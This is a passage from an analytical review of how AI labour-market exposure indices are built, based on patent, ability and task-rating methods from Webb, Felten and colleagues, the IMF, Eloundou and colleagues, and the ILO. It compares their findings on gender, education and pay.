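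They also warned that exposure does not imply job losses, but some press coverage sounded more certain. Kearns's news story on the report, *AI poised to impact high-skill US jobs*, opened by saying that AI "is coming for America's high-paid professions".

### Objectivity and its limits

The main argument for using patents is that the index needs no human raters, whereas Frey and Osborne's results rested on experts' labels for 70 occupations. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* praises Webb's method for describing in "precise, objective terms" what AI can do or may soon do. Muro and colleagues add that applicants pay considerable fees, so a patent is some evidence that its owner expects the invention to have commercial value. Researchers can also repeat the calculation as new patents appear, or extend it far into the past.

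Webb still had to choose the search terms, the rules for grouping nouns and the weights. These choices are general rules rather than opinions about single jobs, so they are easier to check, but a mistake can affect many jobs at once. Closely related occupations sometimes get very different scores. Computer programmers score 1.96 and web developers −0.07, slightly below car mechanics. AI of any kind is unlikely to be so much more relevant to programmers than to web developers, so the gap more likely comes from differences in the wording of O\*NET's task lists.

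Short titles and word pairs also remove context. Septiandri and colleagues point out that "bank" can refer to a store of data or to a financial firm, and a method that matches words cannot distinguish the two. Webb gives elevator installers as an example of a false match in his robot index. His method can also miss real matches. It gives a score of zero to the task of keeping records for precision agriculture, although Septiandri and colleagues found an AI patent on predicting soil and plant condition that they consider relevant.

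Patents also don't measure use. A company may patent a system to block competitors and never build it, or build one and keep the design secret, and inventions take years to spread. Industries also differ in how much they patent. If firms that make industrial equipment patent more readily than firms that make office tools, factory work will look more exposed even if both kinds of AI are equally useful. Septiandri and colleagues suggest that patents on dealing with people may be relatively rare. That would lower the scores of teachers and carers, many of them women, regardless of what AI can do in their jobs.

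The most serious problem today is the age of the patents. Webb's draft appeared three and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. His patents cover speech recognition and some generation of text, but not general-purpose systems that draft letters, summarise documents or answer customers' questions. Clerks and other office workers spend much of their time on such tasks. Their low scores are based on the AI inventions of the 2010s and are weak evidence of how exposed they are to language models.

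### Later patent measures

Newer studies replace word pairs with language models that turn whole passages into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings, even if they share no words. Septiandri and colleagues compared 17,879 O\*NET tasks with the titles and abstracts of 24,758 AI patents from 2015 to 2022. They found the most similar patent for each task and counted the task as exposed if that similarity ranked in the top tenth across all tasks. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed.

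As a result, about 10% of tasks count as exposed however much AI improves, so the index can rank occupations but cannot measure the overall extent of exposure. The new matching also makes mistakes of its own, such as linking addiction counsellors' treatment plans to a patent on planning radiotherapy.

Cardiovascular technologists rank first, with 16 of 25 tasks exposed, followed by sound engineering technicians, nuclear medicine technologists and air traffic controllers. Exposure is highest in jobs that require an associate's or bachelor's degree, which broadly agrees with Webb. The link with high pay is less certain, because many managers score close to zero. Management analysts score above average in Webb's index, at 0.73, but are among the 20 least exposed occupations when Septiandri and colleagues use patents from 2010 to 2022.

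Septiandri and colleagues do not report exposure by gender, age or pay, and their list of the most exposed jobs does not clearly indicate whether men or women are more exposed. It includes several kinds of medical technologist, who belong to a job family with a high share of women, but also machinists and industrial truck drivers. Proofreaders, brokerage clerks and insurance underwriters are among the least exposed. These low scores are hard to reconcile with what language models can now do, and Septiandri and colleagues acknowledge that the patents they used do not capture such models.

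Two other studies find more exposure in clerical work. RAND's *Rage Against the Machine?*, which covers 1980 to 2020, finds that routine cognitive tasks are more exposed to AI than other tasks. Its examples of jobs with many such tasks include bill collectors and, again, proofreaders. Prytkova, Petit and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies*, compared patents filed between 2012 and 2021 with international descriptions of occupations. They found the highest exposure among clerical workers and machine operators, followed closely by managers and professionals. However, their index covers 40 digital technologies, including 3D printing and payment systems, so the result is not specific to AI.

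The newer measures preserve some of Webb's pattern by education, but they do not rank office workers or managers consistently, and they do not confirm his result for men. Like Webb, Liu and colleagues expect AI to shift demand towards lower-paid occupations. Unlike him, they also expect it to shift demand towards occupations with more men, which would leave women's jobs at a relative disadvantage.

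Liu and colleagues get this reversal by assuming that AI will automate cognitive tasks that require little experience, much as earlier machines took over manual tasks. The text of AI patents does not produce it. Webb's patents also include AI that controls engines, inspects products and steers vehicles, which adds exposure to jobs held mostly by men. Much of the disagreement over gender is therefore about whether "AI" includes these industrial uses or mainly means software that does office work.

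## An ability-based index that finds little difference between women and men

The AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) is based on human abilities instead of patents or tasks. *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) identifies which abilities are related to what AI does and how much each of 774 US occupations relies on them. The ranking differs sharply from Webb's. Building and factory jobs, which are above average in his AI ranking, fall towards the bottom, and many clerical jobs move close to the top.

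### How the index is built

Felten and colleagues chose ten applications of AI in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights organisation, had recorded progress since 2010. Four concern language (reading comprehension, language modelling, translation and speech recognition) and three concern images. The other three are strategy games, video games and recognising instruments in music.

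They then surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The answers gave a relatedness score $x_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, for each application $i$ and each of O\*NET's 52 abilities $j$. The exposure of an ability is the sum of its ten scores:

$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_{ij}.$$

An ability that scores 0.5 with every application therefore has an exposure of 5. The exposure of occupation $k$ is a weighted average over the abilities:

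$$AIOE_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52}A_j\,L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52}L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}.$$

Here $L_{jk}$ is the level of the ability that the job requires and $I_{jk}$ is the ability's importance to the job, each divided by the maximum on its O\*NET scale (7 for level and 5 for importance). Finally, Felten and colleagues standardised the scores.

For chief executives, O\*NET rates oral comprehension at 4.5 for importance and 4.88 for level, which gives a weight of 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. Oral expression, at 4.38 and 5, also gets 0.63. Static strength has a level of 0, so its weight is zero. If these were the only three abilities and their exposures were 6, 5 and 2 (invented figures), the chief executive would score (0.63 × 6 + 0.63 × 5) / (0.63 + 0.63) = 5.5. A worker with the same weights for the two oral abilities, but also a weight of 0.63 for static strength, would score only 4.3. Physical demands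 lower a job's score even if its spoken work is just as exposed.

Before Felten and colleagues divided each occupation's score by the sum of its weights, surgeons had the third-highest exposure of all occupations and physicists the fourth-highest. After the division, physicists ranked 61st and surgeons 387th, slightly below average. Felten and colleagues divide because a job that requires many abilities would otherwise score high for its breadth alone. But the division can make a job with a lot of exposed reasoning look unexposed if it also requires steady hands.

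Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries rank highest in the 2021 ranking, while dancers, fitness trainers and painters' helpers rank lowest. Cognitive abilities account for most of the difference, but sensory abilities such as vision and hearing contribute more to exposure than physical ones. Accountants and mathematical technicians both have 80% of their weight on cognitive abilities, yet accountants are at the 99th percentile of exposure and the technicians at the 68th. Sensory abilities make up 91% of the accountants' remaining weight, compared with 53% for the technicians.

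Crowd workers may know little about AI, so Felten and colleagues compared their answers with those of respondents who had graduate degrees or degrees in computer science or engineering. The relatedness scores were similar. Felten and colleagues also found that employers advertising jobs in more exposed occupations asked for AI skills more often. This is some evidence that the index captures where AI is relevant, but employers may want staff with AI skills without using AI to do those workers' jobs.

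### Versions for language models and for single years

The 2021 index gives language modelling no more weight than video games. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, changed this by adding a weight $\alpha_i$ for each application:

$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\alpha_i\,x_{ij}.$$

They set the weight to 1 for language modelling and to 0 for the other nine. The new scores correlate at 0.979 with the old ones, but only four occupations appear in both top 20s, among them judges and clinical psychologists. Telemarketers are now first, and 14 of the top 20 occupations are university or college teachers, compared with one before. Accountants drop from 8th to 128th and actuaries from 3rd to 132nd.

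Occupations can move this far in the ranking despite the near-perfect correlation between versions because scores near the top are close together. Sociology teachers, in 7th place, score 1.77, and accountants, in 128th place, score 1.21. Lists of the "most exposed jobs" therefore depend heavily on the version, while averages for large groups of workers should change much less. In the language-model version, exposure also rises with both mean and median wages across 708 occupations.

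The 2023 version still uses the relatedness scores from the original survey, so it reflects what respondents thought about computers that "model, predict, or mimic human language" before anyone had used ChatGPT.

*AI Unboxed and Jobs* (Engberg, Görg and colleagues, 2024), led by researchers at Örebro University in Sweden, presents a version of the index that includes measured AI progress. It draws on results for every year from 2010 to 2023 on tests that AI researchers use as benchmarks, such as labelling photographs or playing chess. It combines progress in nine of the ten applications with the work content of each occupation. Each occupation gets a separate score for each year, so the index reflects the rapid advances in image recognition in the early 2010s and in language modelling around 2020.

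Engberg and colleagues also assume that social interaction makes a job less exposed, which is not part of the original index. They find that the most exposed jobs are white-collar ones with relatively little contact with people. This assumption could affect the gender gap, since it lowers the scores of teachers and nurses much more than those of clerks who work mainly with records.

### Equal averages, different jobs

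The OECD policy brief *Algorithm and Eve* uses an ability-based measure and finds roughly equal average exposure for women and men. This is consistent with how the index scores jobs. Many men hold physical jobs, which lower men's average, but men also hold most of the jobs in engineering, computing and top management, which raise it. Women more often work in fairly exposed jobs between these extremes, such as clerical work and teaching.

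Women make up less than 35% of chief executives, computing professionals, and science and engineering professionals, according to the brief. Lane's *Who will be the workers most affected by AI?* (2024), the working paper behind the brief, gives 39% for chief executives, so their share is uncertain. Women make up more than half of business professionals, another highly exposed group, and are overrepresented among keyboard clerks, customer service clerks and teachers.

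The 2023 language-model version of the index gives these jobs similar scores. The occupations on the left belong to the groups in which the OECD finds few women, and those on the right are in clerical work and teaching.

| Management, engineering and computing | Score | Clerical work and teaching | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 1.31 | Medical secretaries | 1.30 |
| Aerospace engineers | 1.12 | Executive secretaries | 1.11 |
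| Computer programmers | 1.03 | Elementary school teachers | 1.02 |
| Civil engineers | 0.93 | General office clerks | 0.91 |

A chief executive and a medical secretary have almost identical scores because both need to understand and produce language. The formula leaves out the large differences in their pay, their authority over how their employer uses AI, and how easily they could find other work.

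Two groups with equal averages can also differ in spread. Suppose half of all men score 0.9 and half 0.3, while half of all women score 0.7 and half 0.5. Both groups average 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.8, half of the men and none of the women are highly exposed. With a cut-off of 0.4, half of the men and all of the women are.

Lane finds that education confounds the relationship between gender and exposure, so women and men with the same education may differ in exposure even if the averages for all women and all men are equal.

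The OECD continues to use the index. In a March presentation, *Who Will Be Most Affected by AI?*, Milanez (2026) called it the "key measurement tool" and listed business professionals, managers and chief executives among the most exposed. However, a separate OECD report on generative AI finds women more exposed than men, so readers who want the OECD's view on gender need to check which measure a publication uses.

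### Education and age

Exposure differs much more by education than by gender. Lane finds high exposure in jobs that typically require a degree, such as computing, management and engineering, and low exposure among cleaners, labourers and food preparation assistants. Prime-age workers and native-born workers are among the most exposed groups, partly because they tend to hold jobs with more educated staff.

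Australian data show a similar pattern by age and education, but not by gender. Duran-Vanegas and Tuda (2025), in *The Impact of AI Exposure on Labour Market Outcomes and Well-Being*, used a related index by Tolan and colleagues, which links 59 work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities and those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. They counted an occupation as exposed if it scored above the median. Exposure peaked among people in their late twenties and early thirties and was lowest among the youngest workers. In exposed occupations, 45% of workers had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 10% in other occupations, and average hourly pay was about 45% higher.

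In the Australian index, women made up 48% of the exposed group and 57% of the rest. This works out to about 54% of women and 62% of men in exposed occupations. So an ability-based index can give different results for women and men. The Australian index leaves out physical abilities and ranks computing specialists highest, and its yes-or-no cut-off may also contribute to the gap.

These findings on age only partly agree with Webb's. He also found low exposure among the youngest workers, but he associated AI with jobs that require long experience. In the ability-based results, the main contrast is between people who have just started work and those settled in graduate careers.

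### The IMF's adjustment for complementarity

Felten and colleagues deliberately left open whether AI would replace workers or help them. In *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, IMF economists Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these possibilities with a second index, built from two parts of O\*NET. It measures complementarity, the degree to which an occupation's duties and setting make AI likely to assist its workers rather than replace them.

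One part describes the social and physical conditions of work, including how serious a mistake would be. Pizzinelli and colleagues reason that society is unlikely to let AI fly aeroplanes or diagnose diseases without supervision, even if it is able to. The other part is O\*NET's "job zones", which group occupations by the education and training they require. People with long training may find it easier to add AI use to their existing skills.

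The adjustment reduces an occupation's exposure as its complementarity $\theta_k$ rises above the lowest value found in any occupation:

$$C_k=AIOE_k\,\bigl[1-(\theta_k-\theta_{\min})\bigr].$$

The exposure scores must be on a positive scale, because otherwise the adjustment would raise the scores of the least exposed jobs. Suppose a judge and a clerk both have an exposure of 0.8, and the lowest complementarity is 0.3. If the judge's complementarity is 0.7, the adjusted score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the clerk's is 0.4, the adjusted score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

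Pizzinelli and colleagues applied both versions to survey data from the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. Clerical jobs have the highest adjusted scores, while many professionals and managers move down. Even before the adjustment, women were more exposed than men in every country except India, where many women work in agriculture. Elsewhere, women more often hold service and retail jobs, which are more exposed than manual work. The OECD's finding that women and men are about equally exposed therefore does not hold in all countries. It may also depend on how finely occupations are divided, since the IMF study distinguishes more than 400.

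The adjustment separates exposed jobs with high complementarity, where AI may raise workers' productivity, from those with low complementarity, where it may replace them. More women than men work in both kinds of job. Graduates are also more exposed in both, but they have more to gain because they are concentrated in professional and managerial work. High earners' extra exposure is mostly in jobs with high complementarity. Exposed jobs with low complementarity are spread fairly evenly across the earnings distribution, so the possible losses are less concentrated among high earners than the possible gains.

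The follow-up study *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues, 2025) finds that in jobs with a higher risk of substitution, women at the bottom of the wage distribution more often leave the labour force, a pattern that exposure scores alone do not show.

Pizzinelli and colleagues found no common age pattern in exposure across the six countries, but the IMF is concerned about older workers' mobility. A 2024 IMF analysis, quoted by the business news site Zawya, concluded that younger people and graduates move more easily into jobs with high complementarity, which AI is likely to support, whereas older workers face difficulties.

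These results depend on a judgment about which features of a job protect its workers. Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these features themselves, and they tested other ways of making the adjustment. They also expect the protection to weaken as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more. For example, if hospitals came to accept diagnoses that no doctor had checked, doctors' high complementarity would give them little protection. Workers in protected occupations may still lose out if they lack the skills to use AI.

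### Does the index measure AI or cognitive work?

Because cognitive abilities dominate the scores, the index may mostly measure how much a job relies on cognitive ability. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, tested this across 773 occupations by comparing exposure with indices of cognitive and manual ability. AIOE correlates at 0.85 with the cognitive index and at −0.91 with the manual one. A single factor also accounts for about 88% of the variation across the AI applications, which helps explain why switching to language modelling alone changed the scores so little.

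More exposed occupations pay more, but the association turned negative when Rai controlled for cognitive content. Controlling for routine task intensity made hardly any difference. A widely cited wage divergence between more and less exposed jobs, which began before ChatGPT, also nearly disappeared when Rai added the cognitive control. Rai found the same weakness in a task-rating index that used GPT-4, but not in Webb's patent scores.

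The arithmetic of regression shows how easily such a reversal can occur. If all variables are standardised, the coefficient on exposure after controlling for cognitive content is

$$b=\frac{r_{wx}-r_{wc}\,r_{xc}}{1-r_{xc}^2},$$

where $r_{wx}$ is the correlation of wages with exposure, $r_{wc}$ that of wages with cognitive content, and $r_{xc}$ that of exposure with cognitive content. Take Rai's 0.85 for $r_{xc}$, and suppose that wages correlate at 0.50 with exposure and at 0.65 with cognitive content. The coefficient is then (0.50 − 0.55) / 0.28, or about −0.19. A moderately stronger link between wages and cognitive content is enough to change the sign.

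The test comes from a single-author working paper and uses correlations between occupations, which cannot show what AI does to anyone's pay. AIOE is a weighted average of O\*NET abilities, so it would almost inevitably correlate highly with an index of cognitive ability. The two measures share about 72% of their variation, leaving little with which to estimate a separate effect of exposure.

Felten and colleagues state that cognitive abilities are the main driver of their index and regard this as a strength, because AI is largely software that processes information. If AI affects jobs through their cognitive content, controlling for that content removes part of the effect a researcher wants to measure. Rai's result also does not show that Webb's index is better. Webb's scores may be independent of cognitive content and still be wrong about AI, and Rai notes that their validity remains untested.

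This defence works better for describing exposure than for explaining changes in employment or pay. Remote work, higher interest rates or a change in demand for graduates could also affect cognitive jobs differently from manual ones, and AIOE would correlate with the results even if AI had played no part. If the criticism is right, the OECD's finding on gender means only that women's and men's jobs require cognitive abilities to a similar degree on average. An index of broad abilities cannot show whether a secretary's cognitive work is easier for AI to do than an engineer's, because that depends on their tasks.

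## Task ratings that point to women in office work

A task-rating index can distinguish a secretary's work from an engineer's even when both jobs need the same abilities, because a rater judges each task separately. The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Mouchel and colleagues, who used the study's GPT-4 ratings as the benchmark for their own index, note that employment studies still relied on the study's scores in 2026.

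Brookings used the same ratings in 2024 and found women more exposed than men, the opposite of its 2019 result. The ILO also found women more exposed, using its own index. In both cases, the main reason is that women are more likely to do office work.

### The rubric and its four classes

Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a large language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. In the rubric, the worker has average skill and a laptop with its usual software, but no other equipment. The model can take in about 2,000 words at a time and has no facts from the past year unless the worker supplies them.

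| Class | Meaning | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI could not halve the time at equal quality | Repairing products that failed an inspection | 0 |
| E1 | A language model alone could halve it | Translating a text or summarising a medium-length document | 1 |
| E2 | Halving it would take further software built on the model | Searching an organisation's own records | 0.5 |
| E3 | Halving it would also take the ability to view or create images | Reading text from a scanned page | 0.5 |

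Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 with E2 for their analysis. They chose an integration credit of 0.5 because further tools require extra investment, but they did not estimate the figure from data. They also call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary, and they set it high because they expected real time savings to be smaller than the raters' estimates.

A task counts as E2 if suitable software is easy to imagine, even if nobody has built it. One of the rubric's examples is negotiating a contract. Each side could describe its position to a language model, which would then propose a settlement, so the task is rated E2 even though many people would have to change how they work.

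Tasks that need physical work or a lot of contact with people, such as in-person demonstrations, receive an E0 rating. This lowers the scores of builders and mechanics, and also of carers and nursery teachers, many of whom are women. The rubric therefore tends to give high scores to jobs that consist of writing, looking things up and passing information on, rather than to women's jobs in general.

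### One occupation worked through

The human raters put 75.0% of survey researchers' tasks in E1. The occupation's score, with every task weighted equally, was 84.4%. The remaining 9.4 points must come from tasks that count half, so 18.8% of the tasks are in E2 and the last 6.2% are in E0:

$$x = 0.750\times 1 + 0.188\times 0.5 + 0.062\times 0 = 0.844.$$

A list of 16 tasks, with 12 in E1, three in E2 and one in E0, would give exactly these figures. The score would be 0.75 if E2 tasks counted for nothing and 0.94 if they counted in full.

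Correspondence clerks, who answer letters for an organisation, score even higher in GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 put 95.2% of their tasks in E1, and their score is also 95.2%, so none of their tasks are in E2 and the score does not depend on the integration credit. Legal secretaries are among the 86 occupations in which GPT-4 rated every task as E1 or E2.

Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones in most of their results. They did not weight tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings, and they acknowledge that this produces some odd scores, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

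### How far people and GPT-4 agreed

The human raters were the researchers themselves and people who had reviewed the output of earlier models for OpenAI. They knew the technology well but had experience with few of the occupations. They mostly rated O\*NET's 2,087 general work activities and some of its 19,265 tasks, and often did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who confirms orders by e-mail. GPT-4 rated every task and was given the occupation for each one.

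People and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks about whether a language model alone would be enough. This is less impressive than it sounds. People put about 15% of tasks in E1 and GPT-4 about 14%, so two raters who chose these shares at random would agree on

$$0.15\times 0.14+0.85\times 0.86=0.75$$

of all tasks. The correlation between the two sets of labels was only 0.22.

Agreement between people and GPT-4 was much better on the broader question of whether a language model, with or without further tools, could halve the time a task takes. People answered yes for 47% of tasks and GPT-4 for 56%, so they would have agreed on about 50% of tasks by chance. They agreed on 82.1%, with a correlation of 0.65. The ratings are therefore better evidence of which tasks AI could eventually speed up than of which tasks a chatbot could already speed up in 2023.

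GPT-4's ratings are not fully independent of the human ratings, because Eloundou and colleagues adjusted the model's instructions to bring its answers closer to the human labels. The remaining disagreements often concerned meetings and negotiations, where many people would have to change their habits, or tasks such as counselling, where rules or customs call for human judgment.

Averaging over an occupation's tasks cancels some of the disagreement between the human and GPT-4 ratings. The average occupation scored 0.30 in the human ratings and 0.34 in GPT-4's, and the two sets ranked occupations similarly. Group averages are more reliable than any single task's label for the same reason, but averaging does not remove an error that all raters share.

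### Exposure rises with pay, but some office jobs are an exception

With tasks that need further tools (E2) counted at half weight, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. In the human ratings, 3% of workers were in occupations where a language model alone could speed up more than half of the tasks. That share rose to 49% when E2 tasks counted in full. A later version of the study, also called *GPTs are GPTs*, gives a similar range, from 1.8% to just over 46% of jobs.

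Exposure rose with pay and training, but levelled off at the top. The table shows the scores for O\*NET's five job zones.

| Preparation required | Median income | Average score, human ratings | Average score, GPT-4 | Share of workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | $30,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Some | $38,000 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Medium | $55,000 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 11% |
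| Considerable | $77,000 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 35% |
| Extensive | $82,000 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 26% |

Mouchel and colleagues combined GPT-4's ratings with data on workers' pay and found an average exposure of 0.177 in the lowest-paid fifth of workers, about a third of the figure for the best-paid fifth. The task ratings therefore broadly agree with Webb's patent scores and the ability-based index that better-paid workers are more exposed.

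The indices agree much less about which jobs are exposed. Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with several older indices at once, controlling for pay. Other things equal, an occupation ranked 50 percentile points higher in Webb's AI index scored only 0.04 higher in GPT-4's ratings, while one ranked 50 points higher in his robot index scored 0.19 lower. Manual work often scores above average in Webb's AI index but has almost no exposure in Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Stonemasons, roofers' helpers, lorry mechanics and tyre repairers are among the 34 occupations in which neither people nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks. Many of these jobs are in building, mining and repair, where most workers are men.

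Eloundou and colleagues also compared the human ratings with O\*NET's skill scores. Exposure was higher in occupations where writing and programming mattered more, and lower where science and critical thinking mattered more. Writing is central to much office work, including jobs that need no degree, so the skill results also point to office work.

Moderately paid occupations that typically require some college but no degree are an exception to this pattern. Their median income is about $41,000, compared with $78,000 for occupations that require a bachelor's degree. GPT-4 gave the two groups nearly the same exposure, 0.53 for those without a degree requirement and 0.51 for those with one, while the human raters gave them 0.39 and 0.47. Studies that use GPT-4's ratings may therefore find more exposure among workers in the lower-paid group than studies that use the human ratings.

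### Brookings reverses its finding on gender

In *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues (2024) applied these ratings to the US workforce for Brookings. They found that 36% of women and 25% of men were in occupations where generative AI could save half the time spent on tasks. One of the colleagues was Mark Muro, the lead author of the 2019 report based on Webb's patents.

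The phrase about saving half of the time seems to refer to an occupation score of at least 0.5. Kinder and colleagues appear to use the same cut-off when they report that over 30% of all workers could see at least half of their occupation's tasks disrupted, since women hold slightly less than half of US jobs and the shares of 36% for women and 25% for men average to about 30%. A score of 0.5 does not mean that AI could halve a worker's day, because halving the time for tasks that fill half of the day saves only a quarter of it. An occupation can also reach 0.5 if all of its tasks are in E2, even though a language model alone could not speed up any of them.

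Office and administrative support accounts for much of the gender gap in exposure. Nearly 19 million Americans work in these jobs, which include bookkeepers, payroll clerks, bank tellers and legal secretaries, and the great majority are women. Women are also overrepresented in white-collar jobs that require a degree, which adds to their exposure. Elementary school teachers and nurses contribute less, because AI could save substantial time in only about a third of their tasks.

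Brookings changed three things between the two reports.

| | 2019 report | 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI in patents, including machine control and inspection | Language models and software built on them |
| Scoring method | Overlap between patent titles and task descriptions | GPT-4's judgments of single tasks |
| Statistic | Average exposure, in standard deviations | Share of workers in occupations above a cut-off |
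| Women | −0.06 | 36% |
| Men | 0.22 | 25% |

The change in technology makes it more likely that women will score higher than men, reversing the 2019 pattern. Ratings of language models exclude the industrial uses of AI that raised men's scores that year, and they now count office tasks such as drafting letters in full.

The scoring method also affects the results. A rater can recognise that a language model could write a reminder to a customer even if no inventor has patented a method for it, so differences in how often industries file patents no longer affect the scores. But the scores now depend on the assumptions about work in GPT-4's ratings and on the wording of the rubric. Because Brookings changed the technology and the method together, comparing its two reports cannot separate their effects.

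The choice of statistic affects the size of the gap between women and men more than its direction. A cut-off treats all jobs below it alike, so nurses count the same as stonemasons. In an average, the nurses' moderate exposure would raise women's figure and the stonemasons' zero exposure would lower men's. Office work was rated below average for exposure in 2019 and near the top in 2024, while manual work moved in the other direction. Both shifts would raise women's average relative to men's, so women would probably still have been more exposed if Brookings had reported averages again.

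Kinder and colleagues also estimated which tasks AI could complete without human oversight. They classed a task as more likely to be automated if it was both highly exposed and likely to need no supervision. Office support again stood out, and they concluded that women faced the highest automation risk as well as the highest exposure. The original rubric does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, so this analysis goes further. Its conclusion depends on a generous list of what GPT-4 could do alone, including conveying any information to anyone in speech or writing, which would cover a good part of a receptionist's job.

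Task ratings can also miss a threat to a whole job. Kinder and colleagues give the example of fashion models, whose listed tasks include wearing costumes, applying make-up and posing. Language models can't do any of these tasks, so the occupation scores low, yet retailers could replace fashion models with AI-generated images.

### The ILO's index of 436 occupations

The ILO began its index in 2023 and revised it in 2025. It covers the 436 occupations in the International Standard Classification of Occupations. Many national statistical offices use this classification, so the ILO can combine its scores with employment data from more than 140 countries without first translating American job titles. *The Jagged Global Economy* (July 2026) bases its national estimates on the ILO's scores.

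A language model scored each task from 0 (generative AI could not perform it) to 1 (AI could perform it entirely). *GPTs are GPTs* rates tasks only on whether AI could save half of the worker's time. An adviser might write a report twice as fast with AI and still have to do much of the work, so that task could be E1 in the American ratings but have only a middling score in the ILO's.

For the 2025 revision, the ILO and Poland's National Research Institute used nearly 30,000 tasks and combined AI scoring with expert checks, according to the ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*. The revision also drew on Polish labour data and a survey of workers (Párraga Pérez, 2025, *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*). These checks make the scores less dependent on a single language model. But scores informed by Polish jobs may still be inaccurate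 for similar job titles in much poorer countries.

The index sorts occupations by the mean of their task scores and by how widely the scores vary around it:

$$m_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i t_{ij},\qquad s_j=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i (t_{ij}-m_j)^2}.$$

Here $t_{ij}$ is the score of task $i$ in occupation $j$, and $n_j$ is the number of tasks in that occupation. The ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?* describes six bands. Four of them, called gradients, count as exposed.

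| Band | Mean score | Variation between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | High | Low |
| Gradient 3 | Above moderate | High |
| Gradient 2 | Moderate | High |
| Gradient 1 | Low | High |
| Minimal exposure | Low | Moderate |
| Not exposed | Low | Low |

Two invented jobs with four tasks each show how variation in task scores can distinguish jobs with the same mean. A records clerk's tasks score 0.65, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55, and a consultant's tasks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Both means are 0.60, but the standard deviation is 0.04 for the clerk and 0.27 for the consultant. The clerk's profile fits gradient 4, because AI could do much of every task. The consultant's is closer to gradient 3, because AI could take over some tasks and leave the worker to concentrate on the others.

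Clerical jobs often meet both conditions for the top band, a high mean task score and little variation between tasks, because most of the tasks of payroll clerks, secretaries and accounting assistants involve handling information according to set procedures. Professionals more often combine document work with negotiation, supervision or work on site. The 2025 revision raised the exposure of some digital jobs in media, software and finance because AI had become more capable. The ILO expects software developers to adapt more easily than workers with limited digital skills, but that judgment isn't based on the task scores.

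How the ILO defines its exposure bands affects which workers rank as most exposed. Ranking jobs by their mean score alone could put some well-paid professionals beside clerks. The ILO reserves its top band for jobs with uniformly exposed tasks, reasoning that such jobs leave less for a person to do. This is a plausible guide to which jobs AI could automate most fully, though the ILO did not use employment data to choose it.

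### Women's and men's jobs in the top band

The ILO's figures have changed between versions, and accounts of them differ. The table puts the available figures for the top band together.

| Version and countries | Women's jobs | Men's jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, high-income | 8.5% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| 2023, low-income | – | – | 0.4% |
| 2025, high-income | 9.6% | 3.5% | – |
| 2025, world | 4.7% | 2.4% | 3.3% |

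The 2023 figures for women and men come from the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, some of whom work at the ILO. The figures of 8.5% for women and 3.9% for men average to the overall 5.5% only if women hold about 35% of jobs, but in the United States they hold almost 48%. The figures may therefore come from different calculations. UN News' *AI tools like ChatGPT likely to complement jobs, not destroy them* supports the general size of the gap, reporting that the share of women's employment affected by automation was more than twice that of men's.

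According to the ILO's working paper on the revised index, women worldwide were about twice as likely as men to hold a job in the top band in 2025.

In high-income countries, the gap between women and men grew from 4.6 percentage points in the first version to 6.1 in the second. The ILO changed the tasks, the scoring and the bands between versions, so the increase is not evidence that women's jobs became riskier over those two years.

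AI exposure differs between rich and poor countries largely because people hold different kinds of jobs. According to *The Jagged Global Economy*, managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. Garg and colleagues find that clerical occupations are exposed even in low-income countries, so clerks there can be at risk even though the exposed share of all workers is small. Clerical jobs have been an important source of work for women as economies develop. If AI prevents these jobs from appearing in poorer countries, exposure indices will not show the loss, because they cover only jobs that people already hold.

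The top band is much smaller than the group of all exposed jobs, which made up about 25% of employment worldwide in the 2025 version, 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. The UN News headline *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) refers to this larger group. The group includes jobs in gradient 1, where average exposure is low and only some tasks score high. The ILO treats the 25% as an upper limit on the jobs AI could affect if every employer adopted it fully.

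In a March 2026 brief on gender, the ILO reported that women were more exposed than men in 88% of the countries covered. Over 40% of women's employment was exposed in several countries, including Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Philippines. The ILO also raised its estimate of the share of all jobs exposed in high-income countries from 34% to 41%, while its estimate for low-income countries stayed at 11%.

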